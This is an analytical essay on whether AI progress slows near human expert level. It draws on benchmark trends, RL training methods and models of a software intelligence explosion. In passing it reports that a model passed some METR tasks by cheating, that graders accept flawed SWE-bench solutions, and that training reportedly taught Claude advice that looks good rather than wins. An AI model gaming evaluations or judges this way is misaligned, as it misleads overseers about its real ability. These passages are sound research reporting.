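To check the acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the mathematics index and a measure of task length from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Across these measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them with much more reinforcement learning. Reasoning models started higher and improved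 two to three times as fast as the others.

The other models are the closest thing to a control group. If the slowdown view is right, their progress should slow as they approach the level of the people they learned from. A straight line fit their progress well, which is some evidence against a slowdown. But Epoch AI was looking for acceleration and did not fit a flattening curve to this group, so it could have missed a gentle slowdown.

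The remaining measure, an unusual set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

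Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

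A steady pace on the ECI doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in every kind of work. The size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, and the tests cover only what people thought was worth testing. If developers train models for the kinds of problems test-makers tend to set, the index will rise faster than the models' overall ability.

### The pretraining scare of 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were getting weaker returns from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's next large model reportedly improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had done much to promote larger pretraining runs, told Reuters that the gains had levelled off.

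There had been some sign of a pause, as GPT-4, released in March 2023, had what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run" at the top of the ECI. But measured progress had already sped up by the time of the news reports. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024 on the ECI and to October 2024 on METR's measure. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. That fits the October date well, but it is five months too late to explain the speedup on the ECI, unless the April estimate is off by that much.

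The news reports and the measurements are compatible, because the reports were about pretraining and the measurements were about finished models. Gains from pretraining may well have shrunk just as another training signal took over, as the slowdown view predicts. But they could also have shrunk because good text or money was running short, and GPT-4 was well below expert level in most fields when this began. Developers were able to find a replacement quickly, but the episode doesn't show that they needed one because models were approaching human level.

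### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's measure of task length starts with people. They work through a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful ones take. Then models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The standard method assumes that a model with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

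$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

Human level is hard to define on this scale. Someone who can do a week's programming can usually do a year's, given a year, so no particular horizon marks expert level. A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a capable person a 40-hour work week, however long the model itself takes.

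The slowdown view draws on Kosoy's argument that a long stretch of coherent work is much harder to imitate than a short one. If models depended on imitation, their horizons should take longer to double as the tasks got longer. Instead the doubling time has shortened. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months, or slightly more than a tripling every year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold every year.

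The values for long tasks are much less certain than the trend. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by cheating. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

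ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to include the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test the possibility that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

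Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a series of models improved steadily, its time horizon would grow quickly up to half an hour and then more slowly, even though half an hour has no connection to expertise. The rapid growth below half an hour can't explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025.

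### Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was enough for a gold medal, though a few contestants solved all six.

Ten months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the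 model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

These results don't give a rate of progress, because no common scale covers both a school contest and the Riemann hypothesis. But a person who wins an olympiad medal usually needs many more years of study to solve a problem that professionals have failed to solve for decades. AI went from one to the other in ten months, so any pause at the level of professional mathematicians was shorter than that.

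Progress has been less dramatic on elliptic curves, a family of equations whose "rank" measures how rich their rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches surpassed every human record, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit, and a higher record doesn't settle that.

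Mathematics is also the field where the slowdown view gives the least reason to expect a slowdown. Answers can be verified, so a model can be rewarded for being right about things that no person knew. The mathematical results rule out a general barrier at human level, but they are weak evidence about fields where such a reward isn't available.

### Choosing experiments better than an expert

Research judgement is harder to score, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it. Models and people worked on eight AI research problems, such as choosing pretraining data for a language model. The participant describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it on a single computer chip, and the participant decides what to try next. Everyone uses the same coding agent, so programming skill makes no difference. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in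 total.

Twenty-four experts took part, many of whom had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were paid to read up on the subject beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard.

The main measure is how efficiently a participant uses chip time. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best models went from far below expert level to above it, with multipliers of 0.03 for GPT-4, 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5 months). The fitted trend does not slow as it passes expert level.

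However, the record above expert level is short. At one doubling every 3 months, going from 1 to 2.3 takes less than four months. The interval for Opus 5.5 is also wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary a lot from task to task.

Final scores, unlike efficiency, show no acceleration. On a scale where the naive solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1, the models' scores after the full 40 hours have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The two measures can differ because scores rise slowly late in an attempt. Suppose an expert scores 0.91 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model whose score is always 10% higher will reach the expert's final score in about 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2 although its final score is only 10% better. Whether progress sped up therefore depends on the measure, but neither measure shows a slowdown near expert level.

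The models did not surpass the experts at everything. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. But an attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and the performance comparison does not account for what a model could do with the rest of the money.

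Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system sort 540 of the models' solutions by originality. It found no components that were new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. The models surpassed the experts on these tasks by tuning and combining known methods better, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

A side experiment has a measurable ceiling on performance. Models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Simply guessing that nothing would change from the last experiment gave an error of 0.608, while repeating some of the experiments showed that chance alone produces an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed half of the gap between these two figures. Their progress will have to flatten as they close the rest, regardless of how well human forecasters would do.

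### Work that only people can judge

TasteVal gives participants a clear score to improve. Much expert work has no such score, and models do worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

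Other organisations have found the same gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between models' performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

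Models can be less capable at one kind of task than another and still improve at the same pace on both. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can complete, called their horizon, with figures for work inside OpenAI. When models have to succeed 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's internal work would stay about 18 months behind the benchmarks, since 33 is roughly five doublings. But Naam finds that the horizon on internal work grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If this continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period, though, and the two horizons come from very different kinds of task.

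Language models have improved at work that only people can judge. METR now rates the tests that Opus 5.5 and similar models design as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Two such grades are not enough to calculate a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

Part of the difficulty may be that models don't learn well on the job. Kosoy suggested that a model trained to imitate people might acquire their knowledge but not their ability to keep learning. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and concluded that they struggle to learn from experience. A board game has clear rules and a result, so this weakness isn't limited to tasks without a score.

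### Which comparison could separate the two views?

Developers moved towards reinforcement learning in the same years that models approached expert level in mathematics and programming. As with AlphaGo, an overall progress curve would therefore fit either view if it had no bend or if it got steeper when developers introduced the new training signal.

Comparing fields can help, since a program can check answers in some and not in others. It isn't enough to find that progress is slower where answers are hard to check. A weaker training signal could slow a field down at every level of ability, and the non-event view allows for that. The slowdown view makes the more specific claim that progress in such a field will lose pace as models approach the people they learned from. An invented example shows the difference, with progress in points a year on some open-ended scale:

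| Field | Pace far below experts | Pace near experts, slowdown view | Pace near experts, non-event view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only people can judge the answers | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Under both views, the fields progress at different rates, so the comparison should use the changes within each row. A fair test would need results from several generations of models in both kinds of field, on scales that don't cap scores at the level of human agreement. It would also need to establish the skill level of the people who wrote the training material. Skills that models gain from checkable problems may carry over to other work, which would raise the second row's results above what its own training signal could produce. Companies may also put less effort into fields that are harder to sell or measure, which would lower those results.

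The evidence so far is mostly single measurements. Models are below experts on METR's judgement tasks and in Epoch AI's offices, but progress there may have slowed, or models may just have further to go. The "growing chasm" is a claim about pace, but even if it is right, progress on open-ended work may have been slow all along or may have slowed near expert level.

One experiment in TasteVal comes close to the right comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to work out for themselves what a good result would be. The multiplier of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057, and that of the later Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Between the two models, the multiplier therefore rose about eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. The later model was near expert level, so hiding the score did not slow progress towards that level.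 But the uncertainty is large with only two models and four tasks, and hiding the score during a test does not remove what a model may have learned from visible scores in training.

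## Which training signals take over, and where do they run out?

On the slowdown view, how fast AI improves beyond expert level depends on what developers train it with once human examples stop helping. They have four main options: checking the model's answers with a program, training it on answers it reached by thinking for longer, having people judge work they couldn't have produced, and letting it act in the world and learn from the results. None of these requires a person who does the task better than the model, but each has limits.

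### One training step on a mathematics problem

Suppose a model is training on the question of how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness so they differ, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is 24 and 0 if it isn't. Say two of the eight are right.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that a widely used method called GRPO applies next. If solution $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has an average reward of $\bar r$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the solution's "advantage" is

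$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The training step makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Training repeats this over thousands of problems.

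Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so a method no mathematician has used earns the same reward as a textbook one. When a computer can check the proof or a test can check the software, nobody even needs to know the solution in advance.

But if all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of getting any of its eight solutions right, so it learns least from the hardest problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that no method in this family can make progress if the model never produces a right answer.

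The reward also covers only what the program checks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Since this kind of training works on solutions that a model already produces now and then, it might only make them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

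$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% on it but a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24.

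If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning can only lead a model to solutions that it could already find, even if rarely, after pretraining on human text. That limit could be above human level, because no expert might find a solution that a model finds once in 256 attempts. The 2026 proofs of long-open conjectures show that, in mathematics at least, any such limit is beyond what people had managed.

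Later work disputes that the limit exists. One of the earliest replies was ProRL, a 2025 paper. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises ProRL as finding that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the original model fails even with extensive sampling.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can lower pass@256 even while a model gains ability. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%, so more training on it can't raise that score. But the training does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and rarer ones disappear. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its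 average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to failing all 256.

Chen and colleagues then put more weight on problems where few or none of the eight solutions were right:

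| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| More weight on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The method can learn even when all eight answers in a group are wrong, because it gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average, which would cancel that reward out. The model becomes less likely to repeat its wrong solutions and more likely to try others. The largest gain in the table is 10 points on AIME 2025, which is only three of the test's 30 problems.

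Nobody can be sure what an ordinary model's pretraining data contained, so Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit. The original model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. After training that checked only the format and the final letter, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts absent from its training data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The researchers found a similar effect when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits.

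The dispute is partly about words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 21% of the time. One could say that training only sharpened skills the model already had, or that it enabled the model to solve a problem it previously had almost no chance of solving.

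Sceptics also have new evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the solutions lost in training were to problems the original model rarely solved.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has mastered every step but never puts them together, it may earn no reward and fail to improve. Qu found this in experiments with small models, which needed only a modest number of worked examples to start improving. If the model lacks one of the steps, it has to learn that step some other way. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training,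 Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports gains in pass@128 from training on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but none on problems that pretraining had covered.

Human level may matter for training on worked solutions, because nobody can write them for problems that no expert can solve. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this process three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A small model can get such help from a larger one, and the best models can get it from human experts. Beyond what experts can solve, a model has to advance from problems it can sometimes solve to slightly harder ones, which works only if there are enough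 problems at each level of difficulty.

### A millionfold increase for one GPT generation

Even if reinforcement learning adds ability, it may need too much computing power to take models far. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated that it needs about a million times more computing power for a gain the size of one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He started from two charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. Both plot scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against computing power. Using 100 times more thinking time per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which is twice as many factors of ten as with thinking time. OpenAI's chart for the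 next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Each GPT generation used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than the last. Ord cites two estimates that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking time for the same gain. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time, the result is

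$$10^{3\times 2}=1{,}000{,}000$$

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computing power used for training, because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about equal amounts of both by July 2025. From there, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of that size. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase, after which further gains would take much more computing power.

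The estimate depends heavily on the slopes of a few curves. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. It also cites an experiment, at a much smaller scale, in which a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's factor of a million would become a thousand.

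Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. In January 2026, industry analysts Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains were still coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons have also grown faster than before. This evidence counts against Ord's expectation of weaker progress but doesn't refute his estimate, which assumes that training methods stay the same. Developers may have compensated for poor returns with better algorithms, better training tasks and stronger pretrained models.

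### Thinking for longer, then learning the answer

Ord's comparison suggests another source of training material. If a model does better with more time to think, developers can use its slow, careful answers to train the next model:

1. The model spends a long time on each question, trying several approaches and correcting its mistakes.
2. Developers train a new model to give the improved answers quickly.
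3. The new model starts from a higher level and thinks for a long time in its turn.

AI researchers call the first step amplification and the second distillation. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, using search in place of thinking. The method doesn't depend on human skill because the model produces the examples, which improve as it does.

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt roughly estimated the cost of upgrading the text that models train on. He assumed that GPT-4 had trained on a petabyte of text, and calculated that generating that much with GPT-4 would cost around $10 billion at the prices customers pay. Developers might spend less, because their own costs are lower than those prices and they might need to replace only a small part of the text. But each improved sentence might need many sentences of thinking behind it, and so much demand could make chips more expensive. His final estimate was $100 million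 to $100 billion per upgrade. He guessed that one upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, but warned that this guess could be very wrong.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over three years, that would bring even Cotton-Barratt's upper figure below $1 billion for text of the same quality. But an upgrade has to come from the best current model, thinking at length, which costs much more than producing text of GPT-4's quality does today.

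Distillation works well when a better source of answers exists. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version, however many attempts each was given. Newer models also seem to need less thinking for the same result. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to do the same that December.

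Amplification is the less certain step. Cotton-Barratt asked whether performance keeps rising almost without limit with more thinking. He thought this was probably true of humanity as a whole but not of the language models of 2023. If thinking for longer mainly removes careless mistakes, the first round of amplification will remove most of them, leaving little for the second to correct. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because every game ended with a score. A model that revises its own essay on economic policy has no such check, and may only become more confident in a mistake.

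Checking the final answer doesn't fully solve the problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simple version of the loop, in which the model trained on its own successful solutions. It improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, then levelled off. Many successful solutions contained invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model copied those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed solutions, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

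### Judging better than one can do

For work that no program can check, developers can ask people which of two answers is better. They usually train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the reward. People can recognise better work than they can produce, so a model trained this way can surpass its judges, but only as long as they can tell which of its answers is better.

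A little statistics shows how this signal weakens. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both vary along a bell curve. When a developer picks an answer for its high score, the share of its apparent lead that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality between answers and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the judge's errors. If quality varies by 10 points and the judge's errors by 5, then 80% of the lead is real. Now suppose the model has improved so much that its answers differ by only 5 points, on questions hard enough that the judge's errors have grown to 10. Only 20% of the lead is real, and the rest rewards whatever misled the judge. The judge hasn't become any worse, but training has become four times less effective. Nothing stops abruptly at expert level, so this would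 look like a gentler slope rather than a ceiling.

Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. In Reed's view, training has taught Anthropic's model Claude to aim for advice that looks good rather than advice that wins. Someone who rates the advice without testing it in a game can't correct this.

Judges do better when they know how things turned out. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test using 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and the later Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement,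 so the results don't show that models choose better than researchers in general. But they suggest that a judge who knows the outcome needn't be more capable than the one making the choice.

People are also slow judges. Someone who takes an hour to compare two research plans can make about 2,000 comparisons in a working year, while a program can check that many sums in well under a second. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Using AI judges removes the delay, but the quality of the reward then depends on whether they are right.

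### Learning from what happens in the world

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes rewarding AI agents based on measurements of the world instead of people's opinions. They expect future agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to act in the world as well as talk. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People would still choose the goals, but human skill does not limit this signal, because a drug that cures more patients gets a better measured result even if no chemist understands why it works.

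Reed agrees that AI needs such feedback and concludes that progress will be slow. The internet contains a huge amount of code, and predicting that code trains a model to program. For most other work, people have written descriptions and advice but haven't recorded the steps. There is no archive of thousands of complete business negotiations, for instance. Better learning algorithms can't make up for missing data, and Reed doubts that simulations can, because customers often don't reveal what they want until somebody offers them a product.

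Real results also take time. A program that learns from a one-minute software test can go through more than 500,000 rounds of trial and correction in a year, while a single round of learning from a drug trial can take five years.

Running many copies of an AI system in parallel helps with some of this. A commenter on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that an AI system might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. With 20,000 copies that pooled what they learned, the system would learn 20 times as fast as a person. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the second thousand AI consultants will mostly meet problems that the first thousand have already seen.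 Adding copies also doesn't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

Once a model has learned what past trials showed, it has to wait for new ones, just as human experts do. In fields like medicine, progress could therefore slow close to the limits of human knowledge, even with an excellent learning algorithm.

### Do skills from checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and programming also made models better at law or management, developers would depend much less on slow judges and slow results. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that it does. In his essay, he points to the many companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need special training for every program they use. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level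 AI is not close if they won't.

Dwarkesh Patel illustrates this with a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that her job consists of many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that building a training programme for each isn't worthwhile. He accepts that it makes sense to teach models widely used tools once, during training, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

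Reed makes a similar argument from how companies build these environments. At Mechanize, one of the suppliers, an engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects one failing in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, Reed would expect AI companies to have shown it by now.

Dwarkesh Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that developers spend billions of dollars paying experts to write questions, example answers and reasoning for models to learn from. This part of the new training is still imitation, so the slowdown view applies to it too.

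The commenter under the essay replies that variety may be what matters. Pretraining on enough different texts gave models common sense, which nobody taught them separately. Training in enough different environments might likewise produce an agent that can handle an unfamiliar job by taking notes and reading them later. Dwarkesh Patel's argument also relies on weak evidence about how far skills carry over. Companies would have good reason to build these environments and teach valuable skills directly even if models could pick them up more slowly by themselves.

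In 2026 experiments, skills carried over to closely related tasks. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' work on logic circuits, the shortcuts that Qwen3-4B learned also worked with new variables and on one type of simplification that training had never required. Both are still far more similar to the training tasks than legal advice is. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model had little effect on its general abilities, while training on worked examples usually made them worse. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the early improvement on mathematics tests to models learning to present answers in the form the checking program accepts, rather than to better reasoning.

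Anthropic is more optimistic about broader skills. It reports that every ability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same curve, with no bend so far. Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judges success, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Claude can also usually run the code to see whether it works, even though the goals are vague, while a lawyer who asks for a negotiating strategy has no such test.

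## How much would a slowdown delay takeoff?

If AI improves more slowly once it has learned most of what people can teach it, how much this delays takeoff depends on what drives progress from then on. Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually assume that AI will do the research that improves AI, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Having less left to learn from people might only make this process take longer, or it might keep it from speeding up at all.

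### When each improvement speeds up the next

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster while the number of computer chips stays roughly fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a simple model in which AI researchers write papers to explain what this would require. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips.

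The easiest discoveries come first, so the second doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the first. If it needs six, the two researchers take three months. If the third then needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress at some point.

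Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a parameter $r$, the number of times that software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. One doubling of software then requires the total to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, and the research needed for each doubling grows by the same factor. Since twice as much AI labour is available each time, a doubling takes

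$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The ratio is below 1 if $r$ is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take:

| $r$ | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | a month | a month | a month | a month |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

Even in the top row, where progress fizzles, the software would get about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems improve roughly that fast today, with help from more and better chips.

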